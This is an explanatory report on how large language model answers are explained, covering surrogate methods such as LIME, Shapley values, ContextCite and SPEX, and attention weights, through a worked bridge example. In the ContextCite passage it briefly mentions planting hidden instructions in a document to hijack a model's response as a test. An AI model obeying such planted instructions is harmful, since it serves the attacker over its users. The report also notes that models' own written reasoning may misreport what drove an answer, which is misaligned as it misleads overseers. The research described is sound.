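# Explaining large language models: surrogate models, attention and internal representations, and the engineering skill they require

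## What an explanation of a language model's answer claims

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that step. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody wrote a rule for any particular answer, so even an engineer with all of those numbers cannot tell from them why the model wrote "no" instead of "yes". An explanation of the answer is an attempt to supply that reason. People want one so they can decide whether to rely on the answer or find out what went wrong with it, and regulators demand one for some automated decisions.

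Researchers do not agree on a name for this work. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature sometimes treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms and sometimes distinguishes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" as the umbrella term. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "explainability", defined as the ability to make a model's internal logic and outputs understandable to people. This report uses "explainability" in that broad sense from here on. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of explainability that examines a network's internals and intervenes on them.

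### A question about a bridge

An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A model receives four sentences and a question.

- S1: Builders finished the bridge in 1937.
- S2: The bridge was closed for repairs from 1948 to 1952.
- S3: The bridge is painted red.
- S4: Newspapers in 1950 called the bridge closed.
- Question: Was the bridge open in 1950?

The model answers "no", which is correct, but it could have reached that answer in several ways. It could have used S2, which requires comparing dates, since 1950 falls between 1948 and 1952. Using S4 would be much simpler, because the year in the question and the word "closed" appear in the same sentence. The model could even have ignored the passage and answered "no" because it tends to answer "no" to questions of this form. The example follows the format of BoolQ, a public set of passages with yes/no questions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*,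 Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used BoolQ to compare eleven models.

### From text to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Each layer then adds another vector to the one at each token position. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state, or intermediate representation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a full technical account.

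Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. For a sixty-token prompt, that makes nearly eight million numbers before the model outputs a word. Anyone with the model's weights can print these numbers, but it is hard to say what they mean.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden states by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

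softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of positions, high where the query at one position lines up with the key at the other. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights. Multiplying by V gives each position an average of the value vectors, weighted by the shares, and one more learned matrix fits the result back to the width of the hidden state.

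In a model that writes from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one that can use the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next word from there. Any information in S2 or S4 that affects the answer must reach that position through attention, either directly or through positions in between.

The formula no longer covers every layer of every model. Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, two recent models with public weights, have only one layer that uses it for every few layers of linear attention, a variant without the softmax weights. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that removing the earliest linear-attention layer from such hybrids cut their accuracy at looking up an entry in the prompt to 0.05 or less, even with all the softmax layers intact. A chart of the softmax weights in such a model therefore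 leaves out layers that the answer depends on.

The other part of a layer is a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. It processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues make a rough distinction between attention, which moves information between positions, and MLPs, which transform that information and often retrieve stored facts.

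Attention and MLP alike add their output to the hidden state without replacing it. After L layers, then, the hidden state at any position is a running sum,

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

with h_0 the starting vector of the token, and a and m the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It matters for explanation because one can take a sum apart and ask what each term contributed.

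### From the last hidden state to "no"

To choose a word, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position and rescales it to a standard size. Call the result z. Every token t in the vocabulary has a vector u_t of its own, and the token's raw score, its logit, is the dot product z·u_t. A softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z·u_t) / Σ_s exp(z·u_s)

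Taking logarithms gives log P(t) = z·u_t − C, where C is the logarithm of the denominator. C depends on every token in the vocabulary, but it is the same for all of them, so it drops out when one answer is compared with another:

log P("no") − log P("yes") = z·u_no − z·u_yes = z·(u_no − u_yes)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "no" against "yes". A value of 0 means a tie, 1 means that "no" is about 2.7 times as probable, and 3 means about 20 times. On the right-hand side, the direction v = u_no − u_yes depends on the model and the two words but not on the prompt. What the network has computed about the bridge affects the choice between the two words only through how far z extends along v.

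Deleting a sentence from the passage changes the final state from z to some z′, and the log-odds change by (z − z′)·v. Chlenski and colleagues call this change the attribution of the deletion, and they split it into the size of the shift in z and its alignment with v. Even a large shift has no effect on the log-odds if it is at right angles to v, while a small one along v can reverse the answer. Deleting S3 could change the final state a good deal, since the passage would no longer mention a colour, without changing the "no".

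Log-odds have practical advantages over plain probabilities as the quantity to explain. Some parts of a network presumably raise "yes" and "no" together because the question calls for one or the other, and this shared effect cancels in the log-odds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends log-odds for this reason and because they register partial effects too weak to change the answer.

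The log-odds can also be split into contributions from each component, because the residual stream is a sum of their outputs. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) computes this split exactly. It projects the starting vector, each head's output and each MLP's output onto the answer direction, adjusted for the learned scaling of the final normalisation, then adds the projections and divides by the root-mean-square size of the final residual vector. In one experiment, an intervention flipped the class that the prompt called for, and the gap between the two answers changed by −1.33. Layers 30 to 35 accounted for −1.12 and the late MLPs for +0.25, while the heads that had fetched the answer from the prompt accounted for only −0.36. This kind of split credits the component that last wrote to the stream, although the information may have entered much earlier.

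Because the divisor depends on the entire sum, changing one component also rescales the contributions of all the others. Chlenski and colleagues separated this indirect effect from the direct one and found that the indirect effect was small in the two models whose distributions they plotted.

### Three levels of access

How much of this an investigator can see depends on the model. If the model returns only text, the investigator can vary the prompt, ask again many times and count the answers. Some providers also return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely next tokens. These are enough to calculate the log-odds of "yes" against "no" if both tokens are listed, but not to recover C or any single logit. With the full weights, the investigator can inspect and change every attention weight and hidden state. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models, and those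 available only through a provider's interface are called closed.

Chlenski and colleagues could use the closed models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite because they supplied log-probabilities. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which didn't provide them to users. An outsider who wants to explain an answer from one of those families has only the text.

### Explaining from outside and from inside

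The kind of explanation an investigator can give depends largely on their access to the model. A surrogate model is a simpler or more accessible model that stands in for the one under study. It may be a local surrogate, usually a linear formula fitted to the large model's behaviour on variations of a single prompt. In the bridge example, that formula would give each of the four sentences a weight. A surrogate may also be a proxy model, which is a second language model, typically open or cheaper to run. The investigator then applies explanations of the proxy to the target model.

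A structure-based explanation uses the model's own parts, such as attention weights or hidden states, so it requires access to the model's weights. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that both examines the internals and intervenes on them, so a picture of attention weights alone would not qualify. A model's own written reasoning is a third kind of evidence, but it may omit what drove the answer. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such text is another output of the model, not a report on its computation. Models also do some of their reasoning without writing it down.

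*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce convincing accounts of a model's decisions, but nothing in its training ties those accounts to how the model decided. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

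In the bridge example, most readers would accept an explanation that points to S2, because S2 is the sentence they would cite themselves. They would accept it just as readily if the model had used only S4. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions, and different proxies can give different results.

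### Four claims of rising strength

The explanation "the model said no because of the repairs" can mean at least four things, each a stronger claim about the model's computation than the one before.

1. Dependence: the answer depended on this part of the input.
2. Presence: this information is present inside the model.
3. Use: the model used this information to reach the answer.
4. Procedure: these are the steps the model followed.

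Dependence is the easiest to test. An investigator can delete or alter S2 and measure how the log-odds change. The result is causal because the investigator made the change, but Chlenski and colleagues caution that it measures the effect of changing the input and is not a complete internal mechanism. A null result is hard to interpret, because deleting S2 while S4 remains might barely change the log-odds even if the model had relied on S2.

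A claim that information is present in a network concerns its internals, but the evidence for it is in one respect weaker. Researchers usually test for presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from hidden states, and a successful probe establishes a correlation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such findings on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next one up. If a classifier can predict from a layer's hidden states whether a model will refuse a request, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes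 refusal.

In practice, there is a wide gap between the information present in a model's hidden states and the information the model uses. A probe might well recover the colour of the bridge from the hidden states even though the colour has no bearing on the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides a clearer example. The study collected trials in which a model had answered wrongly and trained a probe on the final layer to predict the right answer. In one setting the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance, so the correct value was in the hidden state even though the model had written something else. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but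 only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

Philosophers make the same distinction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats carrying information about something and using that information as separate criteria for representing it. To show that a network uses information, an investigator has to change that information inside the network and check that the answer changes accordingly. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, such an experiment shows only that intervening at that place changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. The result is commonly an average over many prompts, whereas the question about the bridge concerns one answer to one prompt. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which later components partly made up for disabled attention heads, by amounts that varied from input to input, so a small effect does not prove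 that a component played no part in the answer.

To support a claim about procedure, researchers also need to know what each component does and how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a study of mice preparing a movement, in which matching regions in both halves of the brain show preparatory activity. The activity soon recovered when researchers briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. It took both results to show that the regions are two partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other.

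For the bridge, comparing dates in S2 and picking up "closed" next to "1950" in S4 both lead to "no". An investigator could remove S4 and change the repair dates in S2 to 1951 and 1952. A model that compares dates should then switch to "yes", while one that reacts to the word "closed" should still answer "no". A switch would be evidence for date comparison, but it would not show which heads and layers carried it out, or whether a second route was also active when S4 was present. Barez and colleagues describe this as a standing limitation of mechanistic work, because researchers can find a real causal pathway and still not know whether it is sufficient for the behaviour or is one of several that produce it jointly.

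## Explaining the model from outside with a surrogate

An investigator can explain the model's "no" about the bridge without examining its internals. The investigator deletes sentences from the passage in many combinations, records the log-odds of "no" each time, and fits a formula that predicts those log-odds from which sentences remain. This formula is the local surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.

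*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most practitioners can reach the leading models only through interfaces that hide the weights. A surrogate needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds that, unlike a model's written reasons, a surrogate's scores are based on how the model responded to changes in its input.

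The better argument is that anyone can test the result. If a sentence led the model to its answer, deleting that sentence should change the answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested their surrogate on cases where they had planted the cause themselves. They hid instructions in a document to hijack the model's response, and the surrogate ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

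### Deleting, scoring and fitting

The best-known version is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for classifiers of any kind. The investigator splits the input into n parts and draws a list z of n ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it. The model runs on what remains and produces an output f(z). After enough draws, the investigator looks for the simple model g that minimises

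Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original input, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Usually g is linear, g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, and the coefficient wᵢ is the score of part i.

Each piece of this formula involves a choice, starting with the output f. LIME originally fitted probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that a linear formula can predict any number, while probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Fitting logits removes this mismatch, but the coefficients then describe changes in logits, which are further from the decision a user sees. If "yes" and "no" take all the probability, a fall in the log-odds of "no" from 3.0 to 2.6 lowers its probability only from 95% to 93%, while a rise of 0.4 from a tie increases it from 50% to 60%.

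The investigator also chooses the weight π. Dehghani and colleagues use exp(−(δ/σ)²), where δ is the distance between the altered prompt and the original, and σ is a width the investigator sets. A small σ makes the fit describe light edits, and increasing it brings in heavier deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give every subset equal weight. Investigators must also decide how to remove text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete it, while Kang and colleagues replace it with a mask symbol. Either way, the model may receive text unlike anything in its training.

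### Two sentences that each suffice

Suppose the model's log-odds for the answer "no" are 3.0 on the full bridge passage, 2.6 without S2, 2.7 without S4, and −1.0 without both. S1 and S3 have no effect, so the sixteen subsets of the four sentences produce only these four values. The table compares them with the predictions of two surrogates.

| Kept from S2 and S4 | Log-odds of "no" | Equal-weight linear fit | Shapley values added up |
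|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.0 | 3.825 | 3.0 |
| S4 only | 2.6 | 1.775 | 0.95 |
| S2 only | 2.7 | 1.875 | 1.05 |
| Neither | −1.0 | −0.175 | −1.0 |

The model switches to "yes" when S2 and S4 are both removed, but not when only one of them is. The simplest explanation removes one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect this. It gives S2 a score of 0.4 and S4 a score of 0.3, which suggests that neither matters much.

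A linear fit over all the subsets does detect it. Its coefficient for S2 is the average effect of adding S2. That effect is 3.7 when S4 is absent and 0.4 when S4 is present, so the coefficient is 2.05. For S4 the two effects are 3.6 and 0.3, which average to 1.95. Both sentences now look important, but the formula is off by 0.825 in every row of the table. It is too high when both sentences are present or both are absent, and too low when only one is present.

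No linear formula can do better on average, because the effect of S2 depends on whether S4 is there. The size of that dependence, the interaction, is

3.0 − 2.6 − 2.7 + (−1.0) = −3.3

and the best linear fit spreads it evenly, a quarter to each row. A LIME kernel that discounts heavy deletions would shift the scores from 2.05 and 1.95 towards 0.4 and 0.3. The investigator's setting of σ can therefore decide whether the repairs look important.

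The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are sentences. Imagine adding them to an empty passage in random order and noting how far the log-odds rise when a given sentence enters. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all orders. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write it as

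φᵢ = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n · C(n−1, t))

The sum runs over every set T of sentences that leaves out i. Here t is the number of sentences in T, v(T) is the log-odds with only T kept, and C(n−1, t) is the number of such sets of size t. S2 adds 3.7 in the half of the orders where it enters before S4 and 0.4 in the other half, so its value is 2.05. S4's value is 1.95. Together they equal the 4.0 difference in log-odds between the full passage and an empty one, and S1 and S3 get zero.

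An exact calculation requires all 2ⁿ subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount how Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee connected the Shapley value to LIME in 2017 with a method called KernelSHAP. LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values if each subset with k parts kept has the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / (C(n, k) · k · (n − k))

For the bridge, the weight is 0.25 when one or three sentences remain and 0.125 when two remain. At k = 0 and k = 4 the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the empty and full passages. As the last column of the table shows, this exact fit at both ends comes with an error of 1.65 in the middle.

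The two surrogates have the same coefficients but different intercepts, and one predicts the effects of deletions better than the other. A common measure of this is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. On the bridge, the equal-weight fit reaches 0.75 and the Shapley values reach 0.49. The gap can be much wider on long inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which Shapley-based scores had an R² below zero, meaning they predicted worse than guessing the average output every time.

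Both 0.4 and 2.05 are valid, but they measure different things. The 0.4 is the effect of deleting S2 from the passage the user supplied. The 2.05 is the average effect of S2 over eight combinations of the other sentences, only one of which is the user's passage. Someone who wants to know whether one correction to the passage would have changed the answer needs the 0.4, while someone who wants to know which text the answer depended on at all needs the 2.05.

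The scores differ more when more sentences are redundant. If any one of ten sentences were enough for the model to answer "no", deleting one would change nothing. The Shapley value would give each sentence a tenth of the total, but an equal-weight linear fit would give each only 1/512 of it, because a sentence makes a difference only when the other nine are absent. Something similar happens when a model answers from ten news articles about the same event. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear surrogate fails when many sources repeat the same information, and they advise users to test it on a few deletions that weren't used to fit it.

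A prompt of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, so the investigator has to draw a few at random, and the explanation can depend heavily on which ones are drawn. In the bridge example, an investigator who draws eight subsets at random has a one-in-ten chance of never removing S2 and S4 together. The remaining three values, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.7, fit a linear formula perfectly, with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. A balanced draw would have given 2.05 and 1.95. The explanation from the unlucky draw would even look more reliable, because its fit is perfect.

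### Sparse fits for generated text

Unlike a classifier, which has a fixed set of outputs, a language model can write anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore measure how probable the model's original response remains after parts of the input are deleted. The surrogate fits log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that exact response. In the bridge example, this approximately equals the log-odds of "no" against "yes" if the two words take nearly all the probability.

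Their method, ContextCite, keeps each sentence with a probability of one half and fits the linear formula with LASSO. LASSO is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets most of the small ones to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the procedure, sets the penalty to 0.01. In a fit to all sixteen subsets of the bridge passage, that penalty would reduce the coefficients from 2.05 and 1.95 to 2.01 and 1.91.

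Sparsity keeps the number of deletions small. If only k of n sentences matter, the number required grows roughly as k log n, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed just 32 for a context of 98 sentences. They support the sparsity assumption with counts from news summaries and question answering, where few sentences changed the probability of the response by a factor of two or more when removed. These counts may miss redundant evidence. They would leave out both S2 and S4, for example, because removing either one barely changes the probability.

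The linear formula works well when sentences contribute separately. In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a long context. The response depended mainly on two sentences, and removing both caused a loss about equal to the sum of the losses from removing each alone. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat one-at-a-time removal and scores based on textual similarity. It also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP's weighting did, especially with few deletions.

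Its scores measure how much each sentence influenced the response, but people sometimes read them as citations. A sentence can fully support a statement and still score near zero because the model knew the fact from training. A sentence that the model misread can score high even though it supports nothing in the response. This is useful for debugging, since a list of supporting sentences would omit the one that the model misread.

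Long answers are harder to explain. To explain one sentence of a response, ContextCite holds the earlier sentences fixed and scores only the chosen one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that a man was born in 1990 and then gives his age as 34. The method credits the source of the birth year for the first statement but perhaps not for the second, because the second follows from text the model has already written. Similarly, if a model wrote out the repair dates before answering the bridge question, deleting S2 from the passage might hardly affect the final "no", because the dates would still be in the response. The score also depends on exact wording, so it falls when a deletion leads the model to give the same answer in different words.

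The scores also depend on how the investigator divides the prompt. If S2 and S4 form a single unit, that unit scores 4.0 by every method and the linear fit has no error. Finer units tend to make the fit worse. With single words as units, ContextCite predicted the effects of deletion less well on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting and arithmetic. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement relies on more words than sentences, and that words depend on each other more strongly. Sentences also depend on each other. In their example, one sentence puts John in Boston, the next puts Charlie in New York, and a third says where "he" sometimes travels. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John.

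### Adding interactions

The obvious repair for the bridge is a term for the pair:

log-odds = −1.0 + 3.7·z₂ + 3.6·z₄ − 3.3·z₂z₄

This reproduces all four values. A negative pair term means the two sentences together add less than the sum of their separate effects (redundancy), and a positive one means they add more (synergy). Kang and colleagues use the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why a list of single-word scores can mislead. In such a list, "never" and "fails" each get a positive score, although only the combination is positive.

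*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves the general point that a surrogate's form determines in advance what kind of dependence its explanation can express. When an outcome depends on the product of two features, a decision tree's Shapley value for one feature varies with the other. A linear model's Shapley value for a feature is the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, so it cannot vary with a second feature.

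A hundred sentences would need 4,950 pair terms and 161,700 triple terms, so methods that list every combination stop at about twenty parts. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, avoids listing them all by writing the model's output as a Fourier sum. Each term in the sum covers a group of sentences and switches sign depending on whether an odd or even number of them are present. The bridge example has four terms: a constant of 1.825, a coefficient of −1.025 for S2, one of −0.975 for S4, and one of −0.825 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is the amount by which the linear fit missed each row.

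In real prompts, nearly all such coefficients are close to zero, and SPEX uses this to find the large ones. It takes its deletion patterns from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message. Each measurement mixes many coefficients, and the decoding algorithm identifies which group of sentences produced the signal. The method scales to around 1,000 parts. On one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

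Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They altered the familiar trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Single-word scores attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggested that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction is good evidence that the combination made the mistake more likely, but overfitting remains a guess about why, since the surrogate contains no information about training.

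SPEX requires tens of thousands of model runs. Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX requires about a tenth as many because it exploits the tendency of large interactions to contain smaller groups that also interact strongly. In the sentiment and image-captioning tasks they examined, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from the largest interactions were also among the largest. Decision trees suit such nested patterns. ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and then converts them into Fourier terms. In the bridge example, a single tree would be enough. It would split on S2 and then on S4, and its four leaves would hold the four log-odds.

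Across four datasets with hundreds of parts per input, the trees reproduced the models' outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than linear fits. The trees did poorly in simulations where many parts interacted as a group but smaller subsets of them did not. Butler and colleagues caution that if the trees fit badly, the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning. They also concede that interactions are harder to read than a ranked list of words.

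Thies and colleagues raise an objection that applies to any surrogate. Even with perfect arithmetic, ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which need not be those of the language model. Their remedy, ProxySHAP, relies on the fact that these scores add up:

score(model) = score(surrogate) + score(model − surrogate)

The investigator computes the first term exactly from the trees and estimates the second from their errors. The correction reliably improves scores for single parts. For interactions, its noise grows quickly with the number of parts and the size of the groups, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than thirty parts. For a long document, the investigator therefore usually has to use the surrogate's own interactions and judge them by how well the surrogate predicts the effects of new deletions.

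### When the model returns only text

All of these calculations assume that log-probabilities are available. If they aren't, the investigator can estimate probabilities by counting repeated answers, which works for large effects but takes many more answers for small ones. In the bridge example, removing both sentences cuts the share of "no" from 95% to 27%, which a few dozen answers would reveal. Removing S2 alone cuts it only to 93%, and the investigator would need roughly 900 answers to each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. The investigator could also use log-probabilities from a proxy language model, but that assumes the two models behave alike.

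Dehghani and colleagues measure how much the text changes instead. Their method, gSMILE, alters the words of a prompt and computes how far each new response is from the original. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one text's words into the other's, in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. A LIME-style weighted linear fit then assigns each word of the prompt a share of the change.

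This works for free-form answers, where there is no fixed pair of words to compare. But a distance has no sign, so it shows that the response changed but not whether it moved towards "yes". It also misses small effects. If the investigator collects only the most likely answer for each subset, the distance in the bridge example is zero for every version except those that lack both S2 and S4.

The scores were also unstable. Dehghani and colleagues added one irrelevant token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The average overlap, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. These models are old, and the test cannot separate instability in the model from instability in the sampling. The evidence for faithfulness is even weaker. The models' benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.994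 with how well the word scores matched the words the researchers considered important, but this is based on only three models, and an accurate model could still have an inaccurate explanation.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate in advance so that explaining a new answer requires no further queries. The surrogate is an energy-based model, a network that outputs a low number for a prompt and response that belong together and a high number for a pair that doesn't. It learns from the target model's real responses and from mismatched ones. A second network then selects the prompt sentences that explain a chosen sentence of the response. It is trained to select prompt sentences that fit the chosen sentence well and to leave a remainder that fits it badly. In the bridge example,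 this should favour selecting both S2 and S4, because a remainder containing either one would still fit "no".

One of their experiments shows that a surrogate can imitate a model without capturing what the model's answers depend on. They trained a version of the surrogate only to distinguish the target's responses from those of people and other models. When it had to choose which of two sentences on the same topic a statement followed from, it was right 57.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Training on mismatched pieces of prompts and responses raised this to 84.2%, and combining the two objectives raised it to 95.4%.

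The finished system did somewhat worse than LIME adapted to text-only access. Rezaee and colleagues had a model write short biographies from listed facts, then ran it again with only the selected facts and with only the others. They scored how far each new text still implied the original statement. With a good selection, the first score should be high and the second low. The first score minus the second was 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.228 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.131 and 0.250 for LIME, and was below zero for random selections. They describe their attributions as observational, not causal. If a model usually relied on sentences like S2, such a system might select S2 even when the model had used S4.

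### One surrogate for a whole task

Some users care more about how a model handles a whole kind of decision, such as sorting hotel reviews into positive and negative, than about any one answer. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) train one readable classifier to reproduce the language model's labels on such a task. Their system, ProtoSurE, compares every sentence of an input with a set of prototypes, which are learned points in a space of sentence meanings. The nearest sentence in the training data serves as each prototype's description.

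In their hotel example, a sentence about a spotless room matches a cleanliness prototype with a similarity of 0.92. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about helpful staff and a good breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The total is 2.02 for "positive" against 0.45 for "negative", and a reader can follow each step.

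Across four open-weight models and four datasets, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 98.6% for one model on hotel reviews to 70.2% for another on sorting encyclopedia entries. ProtoSurE needed few training examples. With Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, training on 128 texts gave 96.5% agreement, and training on 1,024 gave 98.4%. The standard version isn't purely external, because it also uses gradients and attention from inside the language model, but leaving these out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point.

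High agreement on labels is weak evidence that a surrogate shares the model's reasons. ProtoSurE adds up the contributions of separate sentences, so it cannot represent an interaction like the one between S2 and S4. And where two cues usually occur together, a surrogate can match the model by using the wrong one. Suppose most passages about closures contained both a date range and a sentence like S4. A surrogate trained on them could agree with the language model nearly every time by spotting sentences like S4, even if the model compared dates. Deletion tests on the target model can expose this, and Wei and colleagues ran them. On GPT-4o-mini, their explanations beat the alternatives, but removing the sentences those explanations picked changed the model's output by a score of only 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the model's own account of its reasons.

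### Dates or keywords

The four log-odds in the table could come from a model that compared dates or from one that only reacted to the word "closed", which appears in both S2 and S4. A richer surrogate would not help distinguish these two procedures, because the formula with the pair term already fits every subset perfectly. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before other methods examine how the model computes with them.

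An investigator can learn more without looking inside the model by replacing text as well as deleting it. Removing S4 and moving the repair dates past 1950 would distinguish the two accounts, and adding the new dates to the surrogate as a variable would give them their own score. But the investigator has to suspect the keyword first, since a surrogate can only score variables that someone chose to vary.

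Even a complete set of such variations shows only how the model responds to prompts. Two networks that responded identically to all of them would get identical surrogates, even if they computed their answers differently. A supporter of surrogates can reply that someone deciding whether to trust the model on the next passage needs to know only how it will respond. That reply holds as long as the next passage resembles those the investigator tried.

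## Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights can differ even between two networks that respond identically to every prompt. An investigator with an open-weight model can run the bridge prompt once and see how much attention the last position, where the model predicts "no", gives to each earlier token. The usual display is a heatmap that shades each word by its weight. If "1948" and "1952" were dark and S4 was pale, most readers would conclude that the model had compared dates.

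The model uses attention weights to compute its answer, whereas a surrogate's coefficients come from a formula that someone fits afterwards. A single run on the user's prompt produces the weights, so the investigator doesn't have to delete parts of the prompt and leave the model with unnatural text. In a standard transformer, attention is also the only route by which information moves between token positions. If every head at every later position gave S4 a weight of zero, S4 could not have affected the answer. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, though, so the investigator has to choose a threshold below which to ignore them.

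Attention patterns often make sense to people. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2019 study of BERT, a Google model that reads a whole text at once rather than writing from left to right. Some of BERT's heads linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and others linked pronouns to the nouns they stood for. Kadem and Zheng treat such patterns as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention, because a pattern can look sensible without causing the output.

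### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight is only one of two factors in what a head moves. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij · f(x_j)

where α_ij is the weight on position j and f(x_j) is the vector that the head makes from the hidden state there, using its value and output matrices. A heatmap shows α and omits f. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a numerical example. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, which is twice what a weight of 1.0 contributes when the vector has length 1.

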